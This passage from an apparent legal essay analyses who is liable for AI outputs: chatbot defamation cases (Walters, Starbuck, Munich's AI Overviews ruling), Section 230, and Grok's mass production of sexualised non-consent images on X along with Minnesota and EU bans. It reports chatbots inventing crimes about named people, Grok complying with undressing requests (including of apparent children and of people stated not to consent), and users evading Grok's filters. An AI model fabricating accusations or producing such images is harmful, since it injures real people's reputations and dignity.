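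The test for telling these users apart comes from "clean room" design, in which engineers build a compatible product from a description without seeing the original. Suppose the same model were trained without a particular copyrighted song or anything derived from it, and the same user worked with that model instead. If the chance of producing something very similar to the song is still above a tiny number β, the copying comes from the user. If the chance is β or lower for every copyrighted work tested this way, the user is blameless. A provider's training method is good enough if a blameless user's chance of copying with the real model stays below a second small number, κ.

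Cohen proves that differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single item can influence a model, meets this standard if the training data include at most one item derived from each copyrighted work. The risk of copying is then at most about

e^ε × β × N,

where ε is larger the looser the privacy limit, and N is the number of copyrighted works behind the data. With ε at 5 and 200,000 works, this multiplies β by about 30 million. Cohen conjectures that a conscientious user could achieve a β of one in a million or one in a billion. At one in a billion the bound works out at about 3%, and at one in a million it guarantees nothing. Cohen concedes that the result is mostly of theoretical interest, but the definition of a blameless user is useful without it.

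A similar test for defamation is whether the same prompt would still produce the accusation if the chatbot never invented facts. A request for the falsehood would still produce it, but an innocent question would not. Leading questions are harder to classify, because a model can repeat the user's suspicion without inventing anything. But an innocent prompt is less of an excuse in defamation, because users can recognise an accusation and check it before passing it on, whereas they can't recognise a chorus from a song they have never heard.

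### Giving an agent a goal

A person who tells an agent to run a news blog makes no claim about anyone, but they control the agent's goal, the accounts it can use, and whether a human reads its posts before they go out. Like the chatbot's provider, they could foresee false claims about real people, though not this one about the councillor. The goal affects how likely such claims are, since an agent told to build an audience is more likely to publish accusations than one told to post the dates of council meetings.

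An AI agent is not legally an employee, so to hold its operator liable, a court would have to extend the rule that employers are liable for their workers' mistakes or find fault in the operator's own conduct. Under the Beijing court's reasoning, that fault is easy to find, because an operator who lets an agent post without review has decided in advance that nobody will check the posts. The councillor would find it harder to meet the American standard for public officials, since an operator who never saw the post can't have known it was false.

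"I never read it" is a weak moral excuse from someone who chose not to read it, as MJ Rathbun's operator did. An operator who approves every post is in a much better position, and is in effect asking innocent questions and deciding what to do with the answers.

### What terms of service can settle

Providers have tried to settle the question by contract. *Terms of (Ab)Use* (Pandit, Blankvoort and colleagues, 2026) examined the consumer terms of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, DeepSeek and Mistral's Le Chat as they stood on 6 November 2025. It found that all six companies made users solely responsible for outputs and liable for them, including when a third party complains. None accepted liability for outputs, promised accuracy, or explained how users could control what the model produces.

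Pandit and colleagues call these responsibilities unworkable because every output results from the model and the prompt together, and the company adds its own instructions to what the user types. A user who gets a bad result can only rephrase the prompt and hope for a better one. This objection is strong when the user asked an innocent question, but much weaker when the user asked for a lie, because that user knew what the model would write without needing to understand how it works.

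A contract binds only those who agree to it. The councillor never accepted the chatbot's terms, so the provider can't use them to stop her from suing it. The terms also don't make the anonymous user liable to her if defamation law doesn't.

The terms affect the relationship between the provider and the user. If she won damages from the provider, it might try to recover the money from the user, if the terms included a promise to repay it and a court would enforce that promise. A European court might refuse to. EU law on unfair contract terms covers terms that, contrary to good faith, create a significant imbalance at the consumer's expense, and Pandit and colleagues think that these terms may qualify. Even if the promise is enforceable, the provider can recover only what the user is able to pay.

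The disclaimers could also be evidence against both sides. Because they don't promise accuracy, they make it hard for a user who accepted them to claim to have trusted the output, or for the company that wrote them to claim that it didn't expect errors.

### Owning nothing and owing damages

The six companies also grant users the rights over their outputs, but in the United States there may be no copyright to grant. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, a federal appeals court held in March 2025 that a work needs a human author to qualify for copyright. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler had tried to register a picture with his "Creativity Machine" as its only author. The court did not decide whether building and using the machine could make Thaler the author, because he had given up that argument. In January 2025, the US Copyright Office had concluded that prompts alone generally don't give users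 enough control over the output to make them its authors.

The law, too, can blame people for content without giving them credit for it. A person who types one line and receives a striking picture may own no copyright in it. If the picture copies a protected work and they publish it, they can still be liable, because infringement depends on copying, not authorship. Likewise, a person can defame someone by publishing words that nobody wrote.

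Chinese courts have been more willing to give prompt writers credit. The Beijing Internet Court's *北京互联网法院涉人工智能典型案例* (2025) includes a dispute over a picture of a young woman at dusk, which a user named Li made with the image generator Stable Diffusion in February 2023. Li had chosen the model, written prompts for what to include and exclude, and adjusted the settings. Another user, Liu, cropped out Li's watermark and used the picture to illustrate an online article. The court recognised Li's copyright because the choices and corrections showed personal taste and judgement.

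The defendant in the livestreamer case argued the opposite in their defense, telling the same court that the script was not their own original work. This made no difference because the court did not need to decide who had written it.

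## When is the model provider treated as the speaker?

The anonymous user who asked why a councillor resigned did not prompt the chatbot to mention a crime, so if the councillor sues over the answer, the obvious defendant is the company that runs the chatbot. She has to persuade the court that the statement was the company's own and, in the United States, prove that the company was at fault. Several German courts have fairly readily treated such statements as the company's own. American judges have spent more time on fault, and Section 230, a federal immunity law, could end such suits before a court considers either question.

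### Publication and fault

The law firm Quinn Emanuel points out in *Defamation in the AI Era* that a chatbot's reply to a single user may count as publication if the company is the speaker, since one reader is enough. On that view, the provider published the bribery charge as soon as the anonymous user read it, before the stranger had posted anything. If the councillor had typed the question herself and nobody else had seen the answer, there would have been no publication.

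Proving publication can be difficult because a chatbot may answer the same question differently each time, and usually only the provider has the records. The Defamation Act 2013 also requires claimants in England to show serious harm to their reputation. According to Inforrm, a media law blog, this is likely to be hard when outputs vary between users and few people have seen the false one.

Proving fault is the bigger obstacle. Under American law, public officials and public figures must prove "actual malice", which does not mean spite. Private individuals usually have to prove only negligence. A model has no state of mind to examine. The company's staff do, but none of them saw the sentence about the councillor before the user did.

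A court also cannot simply treat the company as a single mind. In *Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2026), Judge Meghan Adams of the Delaware Superior Court restated the rule that a plaintiff must show that the people responsible for the publication acted with actual malice. This rule is narrower than List and Pettit's theory, under which a company could be held responsible for what its teams collectively know. At a newspaper, the responsible people are the reporter and the editor, but a chatbot has no obvious equivalent.

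Plaintiffs look for fault either in the decision to release a model that invents facts or in what the company did after a complaint. Courts normally judge fault at the time of publication, so a complaint can't make an earlier answer malicious. But a chatbot publishes a new answer each time someone asks, and by then the company may have had the complaint for months.

### Walters v. OpenAI

Mark Walters, an American radio host who campaigns for gun rights, relied on the earlier kind of fault and lost in a Georgia court in May 2025. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) gives the facts. Frederick Riehl, a journalist, was researching a lawsuit that the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun-rights group, had brought against the attorney general of Washington State. He pasted parts of the complaint into ChatGPT and got an accurate summary. Then he gave it a link to the document. ChatGPT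 replied that it had no internet access and couldn't read the file, but he kept trying and eventually got a summary that described the lawsuit as being about embezzlement by the foundation's treasurer, whom it identified as Walters. Riehl already knew the case, and within about 90 minutes he had worked out that the story was false.

OpenAI won on three separate grounds. The first was that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output as a statement of "actual facts". OpenAI's terms warned of errors, and the chatbot's responses had included warnings that it couldn't open the link and that its knowledge stopped at a certain date. Riehl admitted that he knew the output was false.

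The second ground was fault. Walters offered no evidence of what a careful company would have done differently, and he didn't rebut OpenAI's expert, who testified that OpenAI led the industry in reducing such errors. He argued that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT at all, knowing that it made things up. The court answered that this would in effect be strict liability. As a public figure on gun rights, Walters also had to show actual malice, which he couldn't do because he couldn't show even negligence.

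The last ground was damages. Walters testified that the output had not harmed him, and he had never asked OpenAI for a correction, which Georgia law requires before a plaintiff can collect punitive damages.

The court was right that knowing a product makes mistakes is not negligence in itself. Every newspaper publisher knows that some stories will be wrong. A more specific claim might have fared better, such as that OpenAI could easily have stopped the model from attaching crimes to named people without a source. Walters had no evidence for such a claim, so the judgment leaves it largely untested. Eric Goldman, a law professor, raises another problem in the Technology & Marketing Law Blog's *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*. If courts measure care by industry practice, OpenAI largely sets the standard it has to meet, while smaller companies may struggle to match it.

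The ruling on disclaimers matters more for future cases. Goldman observes that if general warnings defeat liability, this kind of lawsuit can no longer succeed. But Riehl was probably much harder to fool than most readers, because he sat on the foundation's board, had the real complaint, and had seen ChatGPT invent things before. Most people who ask about a stranger have none of these advantages. They can learn from a general warning that some answers are wrong, but not which ones, and the companies that print it also market their chatbots as research tools. Inforrm adds that the court's assumption about readers will be harder to sustain as people come to trust AI more. In the councillor's case, people who saw only a screenshot may never have seen a warning.

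### Lost customers and ignored complaints

Wolf River Electric, a solar installer in Minnesota, has a much better case on harm. Its sales staff noticed a run of cancelled contracts in late 2024. According to PPC Land's *Minnesota solar company sues Google over false AI-generated claims*, former customers said they had read on Google that the company had settled a lawsuit by the state's attorney general over deceptive sales practices. No government had ever sued it. The company blames AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries Google displays above its search results. It alleges that the summary cited several web pages, none of which contained the claim.

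In The Volokh Conspiracy's *Google Missed Key Deadline in Suit Alleging Google's AI Libeled Business* (2026), the law professor Eugene Volokh calls Wolf River's suit considerably stronger than earlier ones because the company appears not to be a public figure and has evidence of lost money. One customer cancelled a $150,000 contract even after the company's chief executive explained that the story was false. Wolf River estimates its damages at $110 million to $210 million. In January 2026 a federal judge sent the case back to Minnesota's state courts because Google missed the deadline for moving it to federal court. The ruling did not decide whether Google is liable.

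Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, has relied on complaints that he says companies ignored. He first sued Meta, whose chatbot had falsely placed him at the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. That case settled in August 2025 without a ruling, and Meta reportedly agreed to hire him as a consultant on political bias in its AI.

His suit against Google lists 22 statements from August to October 2025, including accusations of rape and a criminal record. In December 2023 he had posted publicly about false output from Google's chatbot. A Google employee then corresponded with him, and later wrote that she had tried to help without success and had resigned. In July and August 2025 he sent the company two written notices, and he says its legal department received both before any of the 22 statements appeared.

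On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. Under Delaware's rules, Starbuck only had to describe facts under which he could possibly win, and she found that he had. The notices might have identified the same falsehoods and reached the people who police the AI's output, and those people might have done nothing. She would not assume that Google's legal department was outside that group, since managing such a tool is "certainly a team effort". Google again pointed to its disclaimers, but neither side had put them in the record, so she couldn't tell what they said or who had seen them. She considered Walters different because the Georgia court had ruled after the parties exchanged evidence. She also noted that Delaware does not require proof that readers believed the statement.

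Some of Starbuck's other evidence is weak. He alleges that Google's AI told him it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built it to damage people whose politics its executives dislike. Adams wouldn't rule this out without evidence. But a chatbot's account of its makers' motives deserves very little weight, especially when the user already suspects them, and Google objects that Starbuck can't call the AI a habitual liar and then rely on its statements. The notices are much better evidence, if he describes them accurately.

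Google accepted for the purposes of its motion that a chatbot's output can be defamatory, so the decision does not establish that point. The judge called the dispute "a new frontier for defamation law" but left the novel questions for later (Claims Journal, *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit*, 2026).

A federal court in Illinois has taken a similar course in a suit by James Keene, a former FBI operative, over AI Overviews that described him as serving a life sentence for murdering three women. According to Mealey's *Google* (2026), Google replied that ordinary users who see the disclaimers would not take the overviews as fact. Bot Mutiny reports in *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) that in September the court let part of the case proceed and treated the presence of a disclaimer as a disputed fact. Keene now alleges that Google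 apologised to him privately in 2025 and that false statements kept appearing until late September 2026. Like Starbuck, he will have to prove actual malice.

### Google's own words in Munich

On 28 May 2026 the Munich Regional Court I rejected a version of the disclaimer argument from Google and ruled for a publishing house and its subsidiary, which publishes books and magazines on technology and history. According to SKW Schwarz's *When AI Answers Are No Longer Privileged* (2026), when users typed the publisher's name into Google, it suggested adding "Betrugsmasche", meaning "scam". If they accepted the suggestion, an AI Overview confirmed the suspicion. It linked the publishers to unrelated companies, described subscription traps, and advised readers on what to do about them.

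The trade site PPC Land sets out the three grounds on which the court held that these were Google's own statements:

1. The overview presented the search results in its own words and with its own structure. It opened with "Yes", sorted the accusations under headings and ended with recommendations, none of which a list of links does.
2. It contained claims that appeared in none of the sources. The court gave this the most weight. The first source in both of the overviews at issue was a law firm's article that never mentioned the publishers.
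3. Victims would otherwise have no adequate remedy. They couldn't sue the owners of the cited websites, who had never made the false claims, and if Google had to remove only obvious violations, nobody would answer for falsehoods that take some work to expose.

Google argued that it should be liable only as a search engine is. UTS (2026) explains that Google relied on German case law, and on related protection in the EU's Digital Services Act, for services that pass on other people's information. Such a service is generally not liable unless someone notifies it of an obvious violation and it fails to act. One of Google's precedents, from 2018, spared search engines from checking pages in advance because the internet would be unusable without search engines. The court replied that the internet is perfectly usable without AI Overviews. It also said that Google could compare each overview with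 its sources, unlike an ordinary search engine checking strangers' websites.

The court also rejected the argument that users know not to trust AI blindly. German press law protects people from false headlines even though readers could go on to the article, and the court applied the same principle to users who read only the overview. These overviews carried no warning that they might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would be much less useful if users had to check every link.

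Nobody had to prove what Google's staff knew, because German courts can usually grant an injunction against a false statement without proof of fault. A claim for damages normally requires that proof. This explains much of the contrast with Walters, who sought damages under a system that requires fault. In Munich, the councillor might get an injunction against the bribery claim more easily than compensation.

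The judgment also bears on Goffman's point that somebody usually stands behind a statement. German law strongly protects opinions, even poorly founded ones, and the court classed the claim that the publisher had dubious business practices as an opinion. But the court gave it less protection because an algorithm had produced it and it did not express anyone's conviction. The opinion also rested on invented facts. So the fact that nobody believed the accusation counted against Google in Munich, though it makes fault hard to prove in America.

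The court refused to ban one of the claims the publishers challenged, about a debt collection agency. It considered this claim less damaging, and the publishers had not disproved it. The ruling is a preliminary injunction and is not final. Google said it would appeal (Connor, 2026, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*).

### A search result in Berlin

Four days after the Munich judgment, the Berlin Regional Court II ruled for Google in a trademark case (LG Berlin II, 2026). A company in a perfume group argued that Google was using its trademarks in AI answers that named its perfumes and directed users to cheaper "scent twins". The court disagreed because a reasonably attentive user would see the answers as a way of presenting search results and would know that Google doesn't sell perfume. Each statement linked to a matching result. The Decoder's *Berlin court rules Google's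 AI Overviews are just a new search format* presents the two rulings as contradictory.

The Berlin and Munich decisions conflict less than they seem to. A company infringes a trademark only by using it in its own commercial communication, and Google could be the author of a sentence about perfume without advertising perfume. The Berlin answers also largely matched their sources, while the Munich ones did not. SKW Schwarz therefore thinks the decisions can be reconciled, and that liability becomes more likely the further an answer departs from its sources.

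The two rulings are still in some tension, because both courts asked how an ordinary user understands an AI answer but pictured rather different users. Their disagreement would show in a case where an AI Overview accurately paraphrased a false source, for example if a local blog had invented the charge against the councillor. Munich's second ground would then disappear, and so would most of the third, because she could sue the blogger. Only the point about Google's own words and structure would remain, and it is doubtful whether that would be enough, especially in Berlin.

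Other German courts have mostly leaned towards the Munich court's position. In September 2025 the Hamburg Regional Court issued an order against xAI, the company behind Grok, over the chatbot's false claim that the campaign group Campact was funded by taxpayers. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* cites the order as an application of personality rights to a chatbot's fabrication. The order is a useful comparison with the Munich judgment because it concerned a chatbot, so the court could not have relied on the format of AI Overviews.

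Vetrugno also lists a Frankfurt decision that accepted liability for AI Overviews in principle, although the claimant lost. He adds a May 2026 ruling from Hamm under unfair competition law, which can be appealed to the Federal Court of Justice. He calls the pattern "convergence". He may be right, but his list leaves out Berlin, and an appeal on competition law may not settle how far a company is liable for damage to someone's reputation.

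### What Section 230 protects

American companies have a defence with no exact German counterpart. Under Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, courts may not treat a company that runs an "interactive computer service", or a person who uses one, as the publisher or speaker of information that came from "another information content provider". This protects a company that runs such a service from claims that would treat it as the publisher, if it can show that the information came from someone else.

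A chatbot company sued for defamation could probably satisfy the first two conditions but would have trouble with the third. The statute defines an information content provider as anyone "responsible, in whole or in part, for the creation or development" of the information. The words "in part" mean that two parties can both be content providers for the same sentence. The immunity covers only liability for what others supplied, so a company that helped create the sentence may have no protection.

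A broad reading of the definition would leave little immunity, since even a website that corrects a user's spelling has helped to develop the post. Courts therefore ask whether the service contributed materially to what makes the content unlawful. The leading case is *Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com*, decided by the federal appeals court for the Ninth Circuit in 2008. The site required people looking for housemates to state their sex and sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to match them. The site lost immunity for that part of the service because its own questions produced the alleged housing discrimination, but it kept immunity for whatever users wrote in a blank comment box.

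The result of the test depends on what the user asked about the councillor. With the innocent question, the user supplied a topic and the model added the crime, which is the only unlawful part, so the provider contributed materially if anyone did. But if the user had asked for an item saying that prosecutors had charged her with bribery, the accusation would have come from the user, and the provider could argue that its model only put it into sentences. A leading question about "the corruption" falls between these cases, and a court would probably have to ask who supplied the specific charge.

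In March 2026 a federal court in California applied the test to generative AI in *Bouck v. Meta*. Investors had lost money after seeing scam advertisements for a Chinese penny stock on Facebook and Instagram. They alleged that the scammers had used Meta's Advantage+ Creative tool, which turns an advertiser's message into several versions with new text and images. Judge Richard Seeborg accepted that the tool would not have produced its language without inspiration from the scammers, but held that the language "is still the creation of Meta" (quoted in Goldman, *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy*, Technology & Marketing Law Blog). If the allegations were true, Section 230 would not protect Meta.

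On the same day, he reached the opposite result in a companion case, *Suddeth v. Meta*. The plaintiffs in that case complained that Meta's algorithms had spread fraudulent ads, not that its AI had written them. The judge regarded distribution tools as neutral, so Meta kept its immunity.

*Bouck* is a harder case for plaintiffs than the councillor's would be, because the scammers in *Bouck* wanted the fraud and gave the tool its theme. If a company can lose immunity for elaborating someone else's lie, it should lose it more easily for a lie that its own model made up. But this is one trial judge's view of unproven allegations, and the suit failed in June. Federal securities law bars most state-law class actions over false statements in connection with the sale of shares, and the investors brought their case under that bar by arguing that Meta had helped to make the false statements. A second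 judge used the same reasoning in July to bar two similar suits.

*Bouck* may also matter for fault. Meta argued that software, not people, had reviewed the ads. Seeborg called the argument "confounding", because Meta had chosen to hand the job to software. Goldman objects that this skips the question of when a machine's scanning amounts to knowledge. He has a point about knowledge, but not necessarily about negligence, because the choice to rely on automatic review can itself be criticised.

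### Should chatbots have immunity?

Volokh has argued since 2023 that Section 230 doesn't cover what a model composes, and he repeated the view in the Hoover Institution's *Can AI Libel You?* (2026). He relies on the text of the statute, which gives immunity for information from someone else, and no one else supplied an accusation that the model invented. In *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026), Schneier on Security describes a long and reasonable dispute over social media feeds, where a platform selects posts that its users wrote, but calls AI Overviews "far less nuanced". When the Supreme Court heard *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that Section 230 would not protect AI-generated poems and polemics, although the Court didn't decide the point.

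In a 2023 article on the website Techdirt, the lawyer Jess Miers defended immunity by arguing that a model responds to a user's request by drawing on material that other people wrote, much like the search snippets and suggested queries that courts have protected before. Defenders of immunity also argue that even a hopeless lawsuit is expensive, so a company that could be sued over any sentence about a living person might block questions about living people altogether, including questions about politicians' actual criminal convictions.

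The comparison with snippets works when a model quotes existing text, but it is weak when the model produces a new claim. *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley, 2023) gives an example involving Lemley, a law professor who writes about trade secrets. One version of ChatGPT produced the false claim that a court had found him liable for stealing trade secrets. The model may have connected him with the subject through his articles, but none of them contained the accusation, so they may explain the error but are not the source of the statement.

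Henderson and colleagues argue that immunity depends on how the system works. In their account, a system that only quotes its sources comes closest to an ordinary search engine. One that summarises the documents it retrieves is harder to classify, and a model answering from its training alone resembles a search engine even less. Training a model on human ratings of its answers raises another question, since the company is then shaping what the model tends to produce.

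If quoting brings immunity and summarising doesn't, companies have a reason to build systems that copy, and those systems will also copy other people's false statements. Copying may infringe copyright too, as OpenAI found when GEMA sued it over song lyrics. A company might also avoid adding a safety filter if a court could treat the filter as evidence that the company had helped to develop the answer. Henderson and colleagues therefore reject both blanket immunity and broad liability, and want the law to reward specific measures that make models more reliable. A 2023 Senate bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act, would have removed immunity for claims involving generative AI, but it never became law.

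A company that loses immunity can still win the case, so the fear of ruinous liability is somewhat overstated. A plaintiff would still have to prove fault and, in many cases, harm, and Walters could prove neither. But immunity makes a large practical difference, because a company that has it can often get the case dismissed at the start. Munger, Tolles & Olson's *Jonathan Blavin and Andrew Nguyen Author Article on Section 230* (2026) notes that courts have become more reluctant to apply the immunity to generative AI at that stage. Without it, the company may have to hand over its records and have its staff testify, and the councillor could then find out how often the chatbot had accused her and whether anyone had tried to stop it.

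## Who answers when a user asks a tool for illegal images?

When someone tells an image generator to undress a classmate, the user intends the harm, unlike a user whose chatbot invents a bribery charge. The user has often broken the law, and the provider can point to that. But the provider supplied the means, and most people who order such pictures couldn't have made them on their own, so the user's guilt doesn't determine the provider's responsibility.

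### What Grok did on X

In late December 2025, X gave its users a new way to edit pictures with Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. A user could reply to a stranger's photo and ask Grok to put the person in a bikini, and Grok's own account would post the altered picture in the same public thread. Most of the people in the pictures were women, and some were children.

Two organisations tried to measure the scale. AI Forensics, a European non-profit that investigates algorithms, collected about 50,000 posts addressed to Grok, along with images it had produced. It found that 53% of the images showed people in minimal attire, such as underwear or swimwear. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample from the roughly 4.6 million images that Grok made in the tool's first 11 days. About 65% of the sample were photorealistic sexualised images, which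 implies a total of about three million, or 190 a minute. The group estimated that 23,000 of these appeared to show children.

The sample was large, so the figure of three million is probably close for the group's own definition of "sexualised". The figure of 23,000 for children is less certain because only about one image in 200 fell into that category, and somebody had to judge ages from appearance. Neither organisation counted illegal images. A picture of an adult in a bikini may be lawful if she agreed to it, and the picture doesn't show whether she did. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) describes the 23,000 as a minimum number of child sexual abuse images. The estimate doesn't support that, though it would be a very serious failure if even a small fraction of them were.

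X put the responsibility on its users. At the start of January its Safety account said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would "suffer the same consequences" as someone who uploaded it, according to Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026). That is fair to the people who wrote the prompts, because they chose the victim and knew what they would get. British law now goes further than X did. Since 6 February 2026 it has been an offence to create a sexual deepfake of someone without their consent, or even to request one. Unlike defamation, the offence doesn't require anyone to share the result.

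But the announcement doesn't mention the company's own role, and it shows that X knew by early January what people were asking for. X first restricted the tool to paying subscribers (Rankin, 2026, *EU launches inquiry into X over sexually explicit images*). xAI did not limit image editing for every Grok user until 14 January (Muvija M, 2026, *UK regulator says its X deepfake probe will continue*).

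The limits did not fully work. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites a Reuters finding that Grok still produced sexualised images of people when users said outright that the subjects had not consented. xAI has since reported that in 2026 it suspended 50,000 accounts and sent more than 70,000 reports to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, the American clearing house for child abuse material. Those figures suggest that the tool attracts many offenders and that the company is catching many of them.

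### One group in almost every role

In the councillor's case, the provider never saw the screenshot and the host never saw the prompt, so each could truthfully say it didn't know what had happened on the other's service. The companies behind Grok had much weaker grounds for claiming ignorance. xAI had owned X since March 2025, so the prompt writer was the only outsider who had to act. A single group received the prompt and the original photo, drew the new picture, posted it from Grok's account, stored it, showed it to other users and received the complaints.

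A host usually argues that its users supplied the content and that it can't inspect everything in advance. Here the group's own software produced the picture, and it could have checked the request first. A tool provider usually argues that it can't control what people do with a tool once they have it. But xAI never handed over Grok, which ran on xAI's servers and handled every request there.

X may also have amplified these images. SCL's *European Commission investigates Grok and X recommender systems* (2026) reports that the Commission is examining X's switch to a recommender system based on Grok, so the same family of models could have generated an image and helped determine who saw it. It is still unproven that the recommender spread these images.

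One decent reply on the company's behalf is that a corporate group is not a single legal person, so a regulator has to show which company broke which duty. Ofcom (2026), the British communications regulator, explained in February that it could investigate X, where users share Grok's pictures, but not the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. The Online Safety Act generally doesn't cover an image that a chatbot makes for one person without searching the web, unless the image is pornographic or other users can see it. The same prompt to the same model could therefore fall inside or outside the regulator's powers, depending on where the user typed it.

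The other reply is that integration doesn't change who formed the intention. The prompt writer wanted to humiliate someone, and nobody has shown that xAI did. This is a good reason to blame the prompt writer more, but it doesn't excuse the group, which could have refused every one of these requests. French prosecutors suspect that Musk encouraged the controversy to inflate X's value, according to a newspaper report that Vergnolle cites, but the case against the company doesn't depend on this allegation.

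### Investigations and lawsuits

Ofcom contacted X on 5 January, gave it four days to explain what it was doing, and opened a formal investigation on 12 January (Ofcom, 2026). Ofcom is examining whether X assessed the risk of illegal content, took proper steps to keep users from seeing it, and removed it quickly. It can fine a company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater, and in serious cases it can ask a court to have a site blocked.

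By October, Ofcom had narrowed its investigation of X to focus on illegal content. According to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026), updated on 14 October, X fixed a gap in its age checks for pornography, and Ofcom then set aside the questions about children's access without making findings on them. Ofcom had not yet issued a provisional notice, which would set out a case against X and give the company a chance to respond. Britain's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, opened its own investigation in February into whether X and xAI used people's personal data lawfully when they developed and ran Grok.

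The European Commission opened its case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires very large platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. According to *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), the Commission will examine whether X did this before adding Grok's functions to the platform. Opening the case removed national regulators' powers over the same suspected breaches, so the result in the EU depends on the Commission. The case was still pending on 3 December.

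Vergnolle read X's three annual risk reports and found that none mentioned Grok as a risk. One classed the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, and that X had to assess it either way. If the Commission agrees, a platform won't be able to leave a chatbot out of its risk assessment by treating it as somebody else's product. She also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025.

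In the United States, the main proceedings are private lawsuits. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Law in Opposition to X.AI’s Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2026) lists several. Five children have filed a class action in federal court in California, alleging that people used Grok Imagine, xAI's image tool, to turn their photographs into abuse material. Two families in Arkansas filed similar suits in July 2026 over daughters under 15. A British Labour MP who had criticised Musk is suing over fake images of herself. SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has set aside more than half a billion dollars for possible losses from these and other claims.

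The California plaintiffs accuse xAI of failing to use "industry-standard guardrails". This is a stronger negligence claim than the one Mark Walters made against OpenAI, because they say xAI's guardrails were weaker than its competitors'. If xAI raises Section 230 as a defence, the plaintiffs can reply that Grok generated the images itself.

xAI has meanwhile begun to sue its own users. It accuses them of getting around Grok's technical blocks to make sexual images of people without consent. Such suits are a reasonable way to pursue someone who worked hard to defeat a filter. They are much less persuasive as an answer to what happened in early January, when ordinary requests in public threads were enough.

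### Minnesota bans the tool

Platform rules mostly apply after a picture reaches other people, and a duty to take down posts doesn't help a woman who doesn't know the pictures exist. Minnesota instead made companies responsible for the nudification tools they offer, which use software to undress people in photos. Jessica Guistolise, who testified for its law, told legislators that a friend of 20 years had used a family photo from her private Facebook account to make pornographic videos and images of her. He had done the same to more than 80 other women.

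The law forbids companies to let users nudify a real person's image. An image counts if it shows an intimate part that the original didn't, and is realistic enough that a reasonable person would believe the part belongs to the person depicted. People who apply substantial skill, for example in Photoshop, are exempt. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each violation a company allows. All but one of the 198 legislators who voted supported the law, which took effect on 1 August 2026.

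Jeff Kosseff, a legal scholar who writes on online speech, told MPR News' *Minnesota Now with Nina Moini* (2026) that a company can be liable without fault, even if the person in the picture consented, and even if the company didn't know about the use or tried to prevent it. He called this "basically strict liability" and worried that it would discourage the whole technology.

xAI sued on 27 July, arguing that the law violates the First Amendment, the free speech guarantee in the US Constitution. It conceded that the state has a legitimate interest in stopping people from spreading fake nudes without consent. But it complained that the law also catches images that consenting adults want of themselves, and satire such as a male politician drawn as a shirtless strongman. It also argued that existing laws on deepfakes already deal with the harm, and that a rule without any fault requirement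 punishes companies that ban nudification and enforce the ban.

Minnesota answered that it regulates what a tool can do, not what anyone may express. In its view, xAI isn't speaking when it offers Grok Imagine, and people remain free to make the same picture by other means. The state argued that parody is safe because nobody would take it for real. It added that the harm occurs when the picture is made, so laws against sharing come too late, and that more than half of victims don't know who made the images.

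The state's best argument is about timing. Its claim that the law has nothing to do with content is harder to accept, since the only way to tell a forbidden tool from a permitted one is to look at what its pictures show. In reply to the objection to strict liability, the state cited xAI's own statistics as proof that the company knew about the abuse and could not "play the proverbial ostrich". That would be a good argument under a rule that requires knowledge, but it doesn't explain why a company that didn't know, and had taken great care, should also be liable.

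The state also relied on *MGM v. Grokster*, a 2005 Supreme Court decision on file-sharing software. The Court noted that suing every infringing user may be impossible, which leaves the distributor as the only practical target. But it held Grokster potentially liable because of evidence that the company meant its software to be used for infringement. The case supports both suing the toolmaker and examining its intent.

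On 31 July and again on 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification ban. He held that the public interest "tips steeply in favor of the State" and that xAI had undercut its claim of urgent harm by waiting nearly three months to sue (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban*, 2026). On 2 October the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, put the law on hold while the case continues (MPR News, *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit*, 2026). Kosseff expects the appeal to clarify how far the Constitution lets governments regulate AI, including perhaps what state of mind an AI company must have before it is liable (*Musk's Minnesota Deepfake Fight Could Define AI's First Amendment*, 2026).

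### The European ban

The EU's ban on nudification tools began to apply on 2 December 2026. It is part of the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. The Commission hadn't proposed the ban. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that the member states' governments and the European Parliament each added a version in March.

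According to the Law Society of Ireland's *EU bodies agree ban on ‘nudification’ apps* (2026), nobody may put a system on the EU market if it is intended for making sexual or intimate images of people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material, or if it lacks reasonable safety measures against such use. The ban also covers deployers, the AI Act's term for those who use a system other than privately. A teenager who uses AI at home to make a nude image from a classmate's photo would therefore answer under criminal law, if at all. The ban doesn't cover changes that expose no more of a person's body, such as brightening an existing nude photo.

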